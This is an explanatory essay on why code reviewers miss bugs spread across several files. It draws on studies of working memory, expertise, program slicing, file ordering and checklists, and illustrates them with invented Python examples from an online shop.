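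In *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?*, Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues had 29 students and three practitioners each fix two bugs and write two small programs in Java, with 30 minutes for each task. Working-memory scores had practically no correlation with the correctness of the solutions (0.009) or the time taken (−0.032). Experience was the only factor with a significant relationship to correctness in their statistical model, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in correctness, compared with about 23 per cent of the variation in time.

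This result is weak evidence against a role for working memory, because the test was a poor measure of it. Participants had two minutes to convert as many symbols as possible into digits, using a key that stayed on the screen, so a person could do well by working fast, without remembering much. The programming tasks were also too hard for most of the group. Average correctness was only 26 per cent, and 59 per cent of the participants used the full 30 minutes, so there was little room for a better memory to make a difference.

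The tasks were also self-contained exercises in which people wrote code instead of reviewing it, so memory scores could still help predict how many defects a reviewer finds. Piantadosi and colleagues mention a study by Oliveira and colleagues (2018) in which 109 developers tried to spot security problems caused by misusing library functions. Scores on cognitive tests did not predict who found the problems, and a replication gave similar results. But many developers probably missed problems because they lacked knowledge, since a developer who doesn't know how a library function behaves cannot see that someone has misused it.

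Even a good study of this kind would measure differences between people, so it would not reveal a limit that everyone shares. If a bug requires a reader to combine eight chunks and everyone can hold between two and six, everyone would miss it, and the study would find no relationship between memory scores and finding the bug.

### What experienced developers did differently

LaToza and colleagues watched 13 developers try to improve the design of jEdit, a text editor with 54,720 lines of code. Each developer thought aloud while working on two tasks for an hour and a half each. The researchers classed three developers as experts, two with at least ten years of industry experience and one with three. The other ten, the "novices", could all program and had up to three years of industry experience.

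One task concerned the function `getFoldLevel`, which reports how deeply a line is nested in the sections of text that jEdit users can fold away. Its name suggests that it only looks something up, but it can also change the program's state, much as `charge` does. Participants read in the instructions that jEdit was calling the function only for this side effect, and their task was to find out why and design something better.

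After one minute, an expert said that the function was "just updating a cache", a stored result that the program can reuse instead of recalculating. After 38 minutes, ten of them on this function, one novice still could not see it change anything. Another was explaining it line by line after 51 minutes. The expert had recognised a plan that the novices did not see, which also helped explain why the code was there.

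The experts chose better what to investigate, though they looked at no more of the program than the novices did. In the other task, jEdit was updating its status bar six or seven times whenever the user switched files. A variable named `showCaretStatus` looked as if it might switch these updates on and off. Two novices each spent seven minutes investigating it before finding that it only controls whether the status bar displays the cursor position. None of the experts looked at it. Experience had narrowed their search as well as reducing the number of facts they had to combine.

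LaToza and colleagues conclude that the experts fixed the causes of the design problems while the novices addressed only the symptoms. The evidence is partly circular, because they counted the developer with three years of experience as an expert partly for making the same change as the other two experts on the status bar task. On the folding task, that developer made the same superficial change as six of the novices, after making a false assumption about one component and not checking it. The researchers also chose their comparisons after seeing the data, and they describe the study as exploratory.

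Only one of the 13 developers, an expert, explained that the unusual call to `getFoldLevel` was needed because inserting or deleting text can make the existing folds wrong, so the display has to change. The other two experts had the same code but did not give this explanation, although one found a different way to remove the underlying problem. Experience evidently made the parts easier to understand but did not guarantee that a developer would connect them.

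### Combinations that no pattern covers

Expertise fails to help with a bug only when the reader has no stored pattern that covers the combination of facts behind it. A reader who is new to the code may still have such a pattern, because patterns can be very general. The expert who recognised a cache in jEdit did not need to have seen that function before. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to check whether a function alters the list it receives could find the empty receipt bug in a shop's program they had never read.

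Suppose the shop also sells abroad and converts prices with an exchange rate that it updates every hour. When a customer returns something, the refund function recalculates the item's price and pays that amount. If the rate has changed since the purchase, the customer gets back more or less than they paid. Storing a rate, converting a price and paying a refund are all familiar plans, and the code for each could follow every convention. A programmer who has worked on payments may know that a refund should use the amount originally paid, and would see the problem quickly. An equally skilled programmer from another field might recognise all three plans but know no pattern that connects them. Chunking would still reduce perhaps 30 lines to three items for this reader, but they would have to combine those items themselves.

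No one can learn every such combination in advance. A person with 100,000 stored patterns, the number Hambrick gives for chess masters, could combine them into about five billion pairs. Most pairs of plans never affect each other, and one general rule can cover many of those that do, so five billion greatly overstates what a programmer would need to learn. Even so, the number of combinations grows much faster than a programmer's experience.

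A depth limit can therefore exist "regardless of what they know" only in the sense that knowing each part of a program does not guarantee seeing how the parts combine. No bug has to stay too hard for everyone, because a programmer who has seen the refund bug once can remember the pattern and recognise it next time. The definition of a knowledge failure also has to be narrower, so that the "one more piece of information" that would have revealed the error is a separate fact, such as the tax exemption for children's shoes. If that information could be how the parts combine, every missed bug would count as a knowledge failure, since any reviewer can find a bug once a colleague has explained it.

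## Following data across functions and files

A reviewer can combine facts only after finding them, and the facts behind a single bug may be in different files. This invented part of the online shop's program works out what a customer owes for one item:

```
# in the file catalogue.py
prices = {"mug": 1240}
views = {"mug": 0}

def get_price(item):
    views[item] = views[item] + 1
    return prices[item]

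# in the file checkout.py
def check_out(item, name):
    label = item + " for " + name
    price = get_price(item) / 100
    total = add_tax(price)
    print(label, total)

# in the file tax.py
def add_tax(amount):
    tax = round(amount * 0.2)
    return amount + tax
```

The shop stores prices in cents, so the mug's price of $12.40 is stored as 1240. The function `get_price` adds one to the mug's view count and returns 1240. Then `check_out` divides this by 100 to get the price in dollars, 12.4, and passes it to `add_tax`, which calculates 20 per cent tax and rounds it to a whole number, as it should for an amount in cents. For 1240, the tax would be 248 and the total 1488, or $14.88. For 12.4, the tax is 2.48, which `add_tax` rounds to 2, and the program prints 14.4. The customer pays 48 cents too little, and the shop charges no tax on anything that costs less than $2.50.

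Each file is correct on its own. The error appears only when a reviewer combines four facts from three files:

| Fact | Where the reviewer finds it |
|---|---|
| The shop stores prices in cents | `prices` in `catalogue.py` |
| `check_out` converts the price to dollars | `/ 100` in `checkout.py` |
| `check_out` passes the dollar amount to `add_tax` | The next line of `checkout.py` |
| `add_tax` rounds to a whole number, which is right only for cents | `round` in `tax.py` |

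The number 1240 has no unit next to it, so a careful reviewer might also look at the code that staff use to enter prices. To decide which file to correct, the reviewer would have to find every other function that calls `add_tax` and check whether it passes cents or dollars.

A bug like this is a delocalized defect, one that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining several separate parts of the code. Suppose a colleague's change adds only the `/ 100`. A reviewer who never opens `tax.py` will miss the bug because they lack a fact, which is a knowledge failure, while one who reads all three files and still approves the change has a depth failure.

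### One intention in scattered lines

In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) studied how programmers misread delocalized plans, which are plans whose lines lie in different parts of a program. They observed that programmers who come across one of these lines prefer to guess its purpose from the nearby code, the variable names and the documentation, rather than find the other lines first.

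Researchers filmed six professional programmers thinking aloud as they tried to add a feature to a Fortran program of about 300 lines and 15 routines (Fortran's functions and similar units). The program kept a database of people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Users could already delete a record, and the new feature had to let them restore it during the same session. Three of the six programmers finished within the 90 minutes they were given.

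One programmer wrote the restore routine by adapting the delete routine, where he found a line he did not understand:

```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

According to the documentation, `NCHNGE` contains the number of changes made to the database in the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line that adds one to the count. He was not looking at the main routine, which shows why the program counts changes. At the end of a session, the program saves the database only if `NCHNGE` is not 0. Deleting a record and then restoring it leaves nothing new to save, so the restore routine should subtract one. In his version, the count rises to 2 and the program saves the database unnecessarily.

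The documentation was accurate, and some of the programmers said it was better than average. But it gave only the variable's role (what it contains), not its goal (why the program needs it). Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both, so that a reader who finds one line of a plan can learn what the rest is for. Renaming `add_tax` to `add_tax_in_cents` would help the shop's code in a similar way. A comment in `tax.py` would help less, because a reviewer of `checkout.py` might never see it.

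Another line in the delete routine set the variable `IREC` to 0. According to the documentation, `IREC` contains the position of the current record, or 0 if there is no such record. Four of the six programmers were visibly puzzled by the line. One followed the variable forward through the code and found that the line prevented the next search from taking a shortcut back to the deleted record. A more experienced programmer decided immediately that 0 meant the record no longer existed. His explanation was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program sometimes searched the whole database unnecessarily.

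The programmers also missed a redundant assignment, and this oversight was closer to a depth failure. At the end of each command, the program copied `IREC` into another variable, and during the next command it could copy the value back. Nothing changed `IREC` in between, so copying it back had no effect. None of the programmers who studied this code in detail noticed.

These mistakes only wasted computer time. Letovsky and Soloway also had no version of the program with the related lines next to each other, so they could not measure how much the scattering contributed to the mistakes. Code review experiments with planted defects can test that more directly.

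### Reading everything or only what seems necessary

Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, found that experienced programmers extending a personnel database program used two strategies. Systematic readers traced the data flow through the program to understand how it behaved as a whole. As-needed readers concentrated on the parts they thought they had to change. In the shop's program, a systematic reader would follow 1240 from the catalogue through the checkout to the tax function, while an as-needed reader asked to display dollars might open only `checkout.py`.

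Only the systematic readers modified the program successfully. The as-needed readers had not learned how the parts of the program affected one another, so they missed interactions between them. However, the programmers chose their own strategies. Better programmers may have been more likely to read systematically, so skill could explain some of the systematic readers' success.

In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) asked 12 experienced programmers to modify a 636-line Pascal program that formats text, and found that none of them read it systematically. On average, the programmers looked at about a fifth of its 39 procedures and functions and less than a third of its lines, and never saw even a mention of a quarter of the procedures. Nobody studied more than about half the code, and one person studied only a tenth.

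The programmers read closely the code they had to change or wanted to copy. They spent less time on code that seemed to interact with it, and used charts and the main program mostly to find their way around. They intensively simulated a piece of code only twice. Koenemann and Robertson report that programmers who read code only as needed generally did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Most of these interactions would have become obvious if the programmers had been able to test their changes, which the experiment did not allow.

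They attribute the difference from the earlier study to their program's size, since reading everything takes too long as programs grow. At 20 lines a minute (an invented figure), a programmer could read 636 lines in about half an hour, but would need more than 45 hours to read the 54,720 lines of jEdit, the text editor that LaToza and colleagues used in their study of experts and novices. By the end, the programmer would have forgotten many of the details.

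As-needed reading can also be reasonable for a single fact. Letovsky and Soloway believe that programmers are most likely to accept an unverified assumption when it is very plausible, hard to check and not very important. If looking up a fact takes five minutes, a guess is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess takes two hours to fix, then guessing takes an average of 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes, about half as long as checking.

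If a change depends on 20 independent guesses of this kind, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Checking also becomes worthwhile if a wrong guess would waste more than 250 minutes, as an error in a shop's charges easily might. A programmer who sees only `checkout.py` may not realise that a wrong guess about `add_tax` could waste that much time.

### Can this code lead to that?

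Programmers who decide to check something often need to know whether one piece of code can lead to another. LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, define a reachability question as a search through all the paths a program can take for statements that meet some condition. A reviewer of the shop's program might search forward from `check_out` to see whether anything later rounds the price, or backward from `add_tax` to find which functions pass dollars to it.

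LaToza and Myers surveyed 460 developers at Microsoft about 12 questions that were of this kind or seemed likely to lead to one. On average, the developers reported asking more than nine such questions a day, and 82 per cent of them rated at least one of the 12 at least somewhat hard to answer. The most frequent and most difficult was "What are the implications of this change?", which is also a question for code reviewers. That question is broad, though, and the survey could not show that developers answer it by searching paths.

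Developers with more professional experience, and those who had worked on a program for longer, did not ask these questions significantly less often or find them significantly easier. This fits the argument that experts still need to connect the parts of a program, but experienced developers may also work on harder problems.

LaToza and Myers watched 17 Microsoft developers do their own work in sessions of about 90 minutes. They examined the five longest periods of debugging and the five longest investigations of what a change would do. In nine of these ten, the developer's main question was a reachability question, which took between 11 and 83 minutes to answer. Together, the nine periods took 398 minutes, about two-fifths of the task-related work in the sessions.

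One developer spent 83 minutes working out how the code between two points altered a data structure. This is a larger version of "what else changes this basket?", the question that would reveal the empty receipt bug. Another developer took 66 minutes to find where an error message came from. Searching for its text failed because his project was set up wrongly, and he then followed calls through the code without knowing which ones would run. These times are not typical, because LaToza and Myers chose the longest periods, but they show why a busy reviewer might prefer to guess.

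LaToza and Myers also reanalysed the recordings of the 13 developers who had worked on jEdit. Half of the changes contained a bug, and they could link eight of these faulty changes, again half, to a reachability question. In six of the eight, the developer had made a false assumption and never asked the question. Two bugs, for example, came from assuming that a function did not need to make a certain call because the program would always have made it already. The function also ran in several situations where the program had not made the call.

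The missing fact was often close by. When it was in the code that led to a function, it was an average of 1.75 calls away, but developers had trouble working out which calls the program could really make. When it was in the code that a function went on to call, it was an average of 3.5 calls away, and developers had no reason to think that looking there would change their minds. The three most experienced developers introduced three of the eight bugs.

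Distance matters more when each function has many callers. If every function has four, there are 4³ = 64 routes to a given function from three calls away, and some may be impossible at runtime. LaToza and Myers found that simulating the routes by hand was nearly impossible for developers in programs where many functions send messages through one shared channel.

### Program slicing

A computer can do some of this searching. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, described a method that keeps only the lines of a program that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. These lines, called a slice, form a smaller program that produces the same value at that point as the original does, whenever the original finishes running.

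To slice the shop's program on the value of `total` at the `print` line, the slicer starts there and works backwards. It first keeps `total = add_tax(price)`, which sets the value. That line calls `add_tax`, where both lines contribute to the result, so the slicer keeps them too. The same line uses `price`, so the slicer also keeps the line that sets `price`, and then the parts of `catalogue.py` that supply it. If a condition decided whether any of these lines ran, the slicer would keep the condition and whatever affected it. Nothing on this route uses `label` or `views`, which leaves nine of the original 13 lines:

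```
# in the file catalogue.py
prices = {"mug": 1240}

def get_price(item):
    return prices[item]

# in the file checkout.py
def check_out(item, name):
    price = get_price(item) / 100
    total = add_tax(price)

# in the file tax.py
def add_tax(amount):
    tax = round(amount * 0.2)
    return amount + tax
```

The slicer follows the same route as a person tracing on demand, but does not lose its place. In the full shop program, it would also remove unrelated code such as the search page, so the reviewer would have much less code to search. The reviewer would still have to combine just as many facts to notice that `check_out` produces dollars while the rounding is right only for cents.

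Weiser tested whether programmers already think in slices. He gave 21 experienced programmers three programs of 75 to 150 lines to debug. Afterwards, he showed them short fragments with the variable names changed and asked whether each had appeared in the programs. In almost half the cases, they recognised the slice relevant to the bug, even though its lines had not been adjacent. They recognised other scattered fragments much less often. Weiser concluded that they had probably constructed the slices mentally while debugging. But they may have remembered those lines simply because they looked at them for longer.

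### What slicers and causal debuggers do for users

Few researchers have tested whether a tool that finds slices saves programmers time, though it should if they already use slices. Crichton (2022), in *Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow*, found only two earlier studies of people debugging with a slicer. In the study by Weiser and Jim Lyle, participants with a slicer took slightly longer than those without one. In the study by Kusumoto and colleagues, 34 undergraduates debugged six Pascal programs of about 40 lines each. Students with a slicer took 41 minutes to find all the bugs, compared with 49 minutes for the others.

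The best result comes from the Whyline, a debugger that explains why a program produced a particular output. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers describe how a developer selects a question about the output and the tool helps them work backwards to the causes. A shop developer who saw 14.4 on the screen could start from that number instead of guessing which file to open. Crichton reports that in a study by Ko and Myers, people using the Whyline spent an eighth as much time debugging as people with a traditional interface.

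The Whyline uses dynamic slicing, which keeps only the code that affected a value in a particular run. It also gives users a list of questions to choose from, so Crichton could not tell how much of the improvement came from slicing.

Crichton's own tool, Focus Mode, works with Flowistry, a slicer for the programming language Rust. When a programmer selects a variable, Focus Mode fades the code that neither affects the variable nor depends on it. In a study, 18 Rust developers each tried to debug three short programs, two with Focus Mode and one without.

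Focus Mode helped developers find a bug in a program that splits web addresses into parts. The program removed the last part of the address to process it but never put it back, and the faulty lines came after the main loop. After Crichton adjusted for differences in experience, developers with Focus Mode suspected this section of code an average of 3.5 minutes earlier than those without it. Two developers without the tool never read that far and did not find the bug.

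Focus Mode did not help with a program that calculated medians incorrectly because it divided by the length of the wrong list. The correct list had no effect on the divisor, so the tool faded it, and the developers did not notice that it was missing. Most developers could not find the bug in a third program, which handled commands typed by a user. Two of the 12 with Focus Mode and one of the six without it succeeded, which is the same proportion. Focus Mode did help its users skip some irrelevant code.

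A slice shows the code that affects a value, but not code that should affect it and doesn't. Converting the price back to cents before calling `add_tax` could fix the shop's program, but no slice of the faulty program can contain that line because it is missing. Slicing also answers only some of the questions developers ask. LaToza and Myers found that only one of the 17 important reachability questions in their studies was about where a value had come from.

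### When slices grow too large

The first slicer reduced a 380-line program to slices of about 100 lines on average. It removed almost nothing from a 15-line matrix multiplication program, because nearly every line affected the result. Weiser also sliced a student's compiler with about 500 executable statements, 115 of which appeared in every nontrivial slice.

Crichton cites a study by Binkley and colleagues in which the average slice was a third of the whole program. For a program the size of jEdit, that would be about 18,000 lines, more than any reviewer would read to check one value.

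Slices grow because a slicer has to keep every line that might matter, so it also keeps some that don't. One cause is a function with several callers. If the shop's refund code also called `add_tax`, a simple slicer starting from `total` could follow the call into `add_tax` and back out through the refund code, even though refunds don't affect this purchase. More precise slicers track where each call came from, but Crichton cites a report that some real programs have more than 10¹⁴ possible chains of calls.

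A single condition can also enlarge a slice. One developer working on jEdit wanted to know why a call was necessary. LaToza and Myers found that a few statements contained the answer, but a forward slice from the start of the function would have included code from hundreds of functions. This was because the function's first line could stop the function with an error, so everything after that line depended on it.

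Flowistry avoids these problems by slicing one function at a time. In a sample of existing Rust programs, the code that could affect a selected item made up a median of 32 per cent of the function containing it. In functions of at least 55 lines, the median was 15 per cent. Flowistry's Focus Mode also shows the code that the selected item affects, which raises the overall median to 84 per cent.

This approach would show the shop's reviewer that `total` depends on `price` and `add_tax`, but it would miss the rounding, which is in another function. Crichton thinks a slicer limited to one function probably won't help when the relevant code spans dozens of functions and files. A whole-program slicer can follow data across those boundaries, but it may return too much code to read.

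A reviewer also has to know what to slice. The people in these user studies were debugging, so they knew something was wrong. Someone who expected 14.88 and sees 14.4 on the screen has a reason to ask about `total`. If a reviewer sees only a new `/ 100` in `checkout.py`, they have no wrong output to start from and may have no reason to ask what happens to the price next.

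## Code review experiments with defects spread over several places

Researchers measure how well reviewers find bugs by planting some in a code change and counting how many each reviewer reports. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) also tested each reviewer's working memory. They were the first to study whether reviewers with more working memory find more bugs.

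### Three reviews of a text editor

Fifty people completed the experiment, 46 of them professionals. They worked in a web browser and took a median of 84 minutes. Fifteen were from one software company and worked in a quiet room there, while the others took part online. Each person reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit, which none of them had worked on. The small change always came first, and the two large ones followed in random order.

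| Code change | Files | Lines shown | Bugs | Delocalized defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 3 |

Participants saw the old and new code side by side and could expand the view to show each changed function in full. They could not open the rest of jEdit, but they didn't need it to notice any of the bugs. This rules out one common kind of knowledge failure, in which the reviewer never opens the file that contains the missing fact. Participants could still lack other knowledge or skip code they were shown.

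The small change let users rearrange the columns in jEdit's file browser. Its delocalized defect was a function call with two inputs in the wrong order. Here is a simplified version in Python:

```
# in one file
def column_moved(old, new):
    column = columns.pop(old)
    columns.insert(new, column)

# in another file
def on_drag(event):
    column_moved(event.new, event.old)
```

The function `column_moved` removes a column from its old position in the list and inserts it at the new one. Suppose the columns are size, type and date, and a user drags size from position 0 to position 2 (Python counts from 0). The order should become type, date, size. But `on_drag` passes 2 as the old position and 0 as the new one, so the program moves date to the front, giving the order date, size, type. To find the bug, a reviewer has to combine two facts by comparing the order of the inputs in the definition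 with their order in the call.

### Memory scores and the bugs people found

After the reviews, 45 of the participants took an optional memory test. They saw a series of letters, solved a simple sum after each one, and then had to recall the letters. Each correct letter earned a point, up to 50. The average score was 41.9.

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare these scores with the number of bugs each person had found. Tau measures how consistently, across all pairs of participants, the one with the higher memory score also found more bugs. It is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if the opposite is true of every pair, and about 0 if there is no relationship. Without ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean that 62 per cent of pairs fitted the pattern and 38 per cent did not.

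For delocalized defects, tau was 0.24 (*p* = 0.019). For local bugs, which a reader can find by looking at one part of the change, it was −0.01. This is the pattern to expect if working memory helps reviewers mainly when they have to combine facts from different places. However, several other factors were related to finding delocalized defects at least as strongly:

| Factor | Tau for delocalized defects | Tau for local bugs |
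|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Taking part at the company | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Memory score | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Height of the screen | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Experience with Java | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Time spent reviewing had the strongest relationship with finding bugs spread over several places. Professional experience had as strong a relationship as working memory, and screen height had one nearly as strong. Working memory differed from the other three only in having no relationship with local bugs. People who spent more time reviewing, had more experience or had taller screens tended to find more bugs of both kinds.

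The researchers also built a statistical model that combined reviewing time, memory score, review practice and the setting. It accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in how many of the six delocalized defects participants found. Scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more of these defects, as was reviewing for 40 minutes longer. Forty minutes is a large difference, since participants spent an average of about an hour on the three reviews.

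Bergersen and Gustafsson found that working memory did not improve their prediction of programming skill once they had accounted for programming knowledge. Baum and colleagues found that it did add predictive value alongside review practice, perhaps because none of their participants knew the code well. They did not measure programming knowledge directly, though, so the two results are hard to compare.

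The evidence for a link with memory is also fairly weak. There were only six delocalized defects, and participants found an average of 2.1 of them. The researchers predicted the direction of the relationship in advance and used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.037, above the 0.025 threshold required after correcting for two tests. Half the participants scored 45 or more on the memory test, so it did not distinguish well between the top scorers. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 finished all three reviews. Those who left had done worse on the small review and had less practice at reviewing.

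Baum and colleagues noticed that people with low memory scores rarely found many delocalized defects, while people with high scores varied widely. A good memory may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for finding many of these defects. The researchers conclude that reviewing skill is mostly learned rather than innate. They also suggest assigning changes with more potential for delocalized defects to reviewers who do well on a memory test. Because the correlation is modest, a team would probably gain more from giving its reviewers enough time.

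### The same bug in a larger change

A delocalized defect is not always harder to find than a local bug. These percentages, worked out from the averages that Baum and colleagues report, show how often participants found each kind:

| | Small change | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local bugs | 50% | 38% |
| Delocalized defects | 76% | 27% |

In the small change, participants found the swapped inputs more often than the two local bugs, both mistakes in checking whether a position was valid. Comparing a definition with a call is easy when they are almost next to each other. In the large changes, participants found delocalized defects less often than local bugs. But these were different bugs, and some may have been harder for other reasons.

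For a fairer comparison, the researchers had planted two more pairs of swapped inputs in large change A. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76 per cent) found the swap. Among the 25 who reviewed change A as their first large change, nine (36 per cent) found one of the swaps there and eight (32 per cent) found the other. Nineteen of these 25 had found the swap in the small change. The other six found neither swap in change A.

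Finding a swap always requires comparing a definition with a call, so the number of facts to combine was the same each time, but the number of pairs to search was different. The small change had three separate parts, such as a changed function, which form three pairs. Change A had 15 parts, which form 105 pairs. A reviewer who checks every call against its definition can ignore most of these pairs, but one who reads from top to bottom hoping to notice a mismatch has far more chances to miss it.

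Working memory could also explain the drop if the larger change overloaded people, but then participants with low memory scores should have shown the largest drop. Baum and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference, although they could easily have missed one with a sample of this size. They caution that they cannot tell whether participants were overloaded despite trying hard or chose to put in less effort than the larger change needed.

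Their figures on time suggest that effort was at least part of the reason. Participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the 31 lines of the small change, about 16 seconds a line, and 24 minutes on the 490 lines of change A, about three seconds a line. Much of change A was code that had only been moved, so it needed less attention per line, but a fivefold difference is still large.

Tiredness seems to have mattered less. People who reviewed change A last found its two swaps 40 and 32 per cent of the time, about as often as those who reviewed it earlier. But the small change always came first, so the experiment could not fully separate the effects of its size and its position.

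### Bugs in the first file and the last

The order of the files in a review can also matter. GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, lists changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers are more likely to miss a bug in a file near the end of the list.

Their 106 participants reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped the positions of the two bugs for about half the participants by renaming the files.

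One bug was in code that calculates a customer's discount. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10 per cent off, but the code gave the discount only if the level was greater than 2 and less than 5, so customers at level 2 paid the full price. The other bug was in code that sets shipping costs by country. In Java, a list of cases like this normally needs `break` after each case, or the program carries on into the next one. The `break` after the United Kingdom was missing, so the program multiplied the cost for British customers by 1.27 and then doubled it.

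| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that participants had 64 per cent lower odds of finding the discount bug when its file came last than when it came first. The odds, meaning the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, were 34/22 (1.55) when the file came first and 18/32 (0.56) when it came last. The probability of finding the bug fell by less, from 61 to 36 per cent, a relative drop of about 41 per cent. For the shipping bug, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

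The researchers suggest that reviewers' attention may decline as they work through a list, or that the earlier files may use up their working memory. The design of the experiment favours the attention explanation. The first and last files were unrelated, so a reviewer did not have to remember anything from one to find the bug in the other. The comment and the faulty condition in the discount bug were also only a few lines apart. If working memory is a small store whose contents can be replaced, a reviewer could forget the first four files and start the fifth with all of it available.

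Participants also had the last file on screen for less time, an average of 6.1 minutes compared with 8.6 for the first. Less time alone can lead people to find fewer bugs, regardless of their working-memory capacity.

Fregnan and colleagues suspect that detection of the discount bug suffered more because the bug takes more effort to find. The reviewer has to understand the comment, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that an experienced programmer can spot without understanding the calculation. One participant reported always checking for it, having forgotten it in the past. This explanation agrees with research on expertise, but the researchers proposed it afterwards and did not test it.

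Most participants did not believe that a file's position had affected them. For the discount bug, 77 of the 106 rejected the idea. Individual reviewers could not really have known, because each saw the files in only one order.

### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

In the same study, Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. They found that files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for differences such as the number of changed lines. But a file with few comments may simply contain few mistakes, so one has to look at what happened to later files afterwards to learn whether reviewers miss more bugs in them.

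Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, attempted this with 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. For each file with a later change, they checked whether the next change was a bug fix, which they recognised by words such as "bug", "fix" and "fail" in its description. If it was, they assumed that the earlier review had probably missed a bug.

By this measure, 56.7 per cent of the files in first position contained a missed bug, compared with 61.5 per cent of those in position 30. With more than 750,000 cases, even a tiny difference like this one is statistically significant. The correlation between a file's position and a later bug fix was 0.022, so position accounted for about 0.05 per cent of the variation.

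The difference may not be due to position, because the files were not in random order. A file's position depends on its name and folder, which are related to what the file does, and the researchers did not account for how complex the files were or how often programmers changed them. Position is also related to the size of the pull request, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a file in position 30. Many reviewers also don't follow the list. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 42.4 per cent said that they read the files in the default order.

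The measure of missed bugs is also rough. When someone fixes a bug in a file, the measure counts the most recent review of that file as a failure, even if the bug is ten years old. The base rate is 57 per cent, so the measure probably counts many reviews that missed nothing. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as associations.

They also misstate the earlier result, saying that bugs in the first file were 64 per cent more likely to be detected than bugs in the last. The discount bug was about 69 per cent more likely to be found when it was in the first file than when it was in the last (61 against 36 per cent), and the shipping bug showed no clear difference.

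Their data on comments are more informative about attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any one file would get a comment by 8.7 per cent, so ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60 per cent. Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than other files. Reviewers may have sensed that these files were difficult, but their comments did not prevent the need for later fixes. A comment about a variable's name, for example, would not help with a bug that depends on another file.

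The results for size are harder to explain. The rate of later bug fixes was above 60 per cent for pull requests with two or three files, 35 per cent for those with ten, and above 59 per cent for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. Alternatively, programmers may often use small pull requests for code that already causes trouble and will soon need fixing again. This result does not contradict the findings of Baum and colleagues, who compared the same kind of bug in changes of different sizes.

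### Reading techniques and checklists

If reviewers miss delocalized defects because they read code piece by piece, a better method of reading might help. In the early 2000s, Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood thought that these defects had become more common with object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many units that combine data with functions. They developed a technique for finding the defects that led the reviewer through the code in a particular order and was based on abstraction, which means describing what a piece of code does without its details.

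According to Baum and colleagues, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood tested the technique in a series of experiments and found no significant effect on the share of defects reviewers found. They did not analyse how many defects reviewers found per hour, a measure on which Abdelnabi and colleagues (2004) found an improvement. The technique may therefore save time, but there is little evidence that it reveals defects reviewers would otherwise miss.

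A checklist is simpler to use, and it means reviewers do not have to keep in mind what to look for while reading. Researchers tested this with 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, who reviewed the same three jEdit changes as in the study by Baum and colleagues. Some had no help, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided version that took them through the same items one function at a time and highlighted the code to examine.

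The developers found few bugs with any of these methods. On average, they found 12.5 per cent of the bugs in the small change, 7.5 per cent in change A and 2.4 per cent in change B, whereas Baum and colleagues' participants found 59, 35 and 35 per cent. Most of the developers did not regularly review code, and many answered questions about the changes incorrectly. A checklist can remind someone to compare the inputs in a call with those in the definition, but it cannot help much if they do not understand what the code does.

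Reviewers found so few bugs that differences between the groups are unreliable. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with change B, where its users found more bugs per minute and reported less mental strain. The guided version seemed to help with the small change, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences such as stress. The guided version also added about half an hour to the experiment. Each bug had at least one related checklist item, which made the test easier than real reviews, where nobody knows beforehand which bugs to list.

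In the small change, developers who reported more mental strain found more bugs. If overload were the main problem, they should have found fewer. These developers may have tried hardest, which would fit the suggestion that reviewers often miss bugs because they don't try hard enough. Making a review feel easier may not help reviewers who put in too little effort.

### Reordering and splitting changes

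A review tool could also reduce the load by showing related code together. If the definition of `column_moved` appeared directly above the line that calls it, the reviewer would not have to remember one while searching for the other. Baum and colleagues had proposed rules for ordering the parts of a change in this way and tested them in the two large reviews.

Each of the 18 participants reviewed two large changes, one in an order that followed the rules and one in an order that broke them as badly as possible without splitting up any file. They found a median of 8.7 bugs an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. Participants varied so much that this difference, though large, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). The difference was larger among the 11 participants with below-median memory scores, as the researchers had expected, but it was still not significant.

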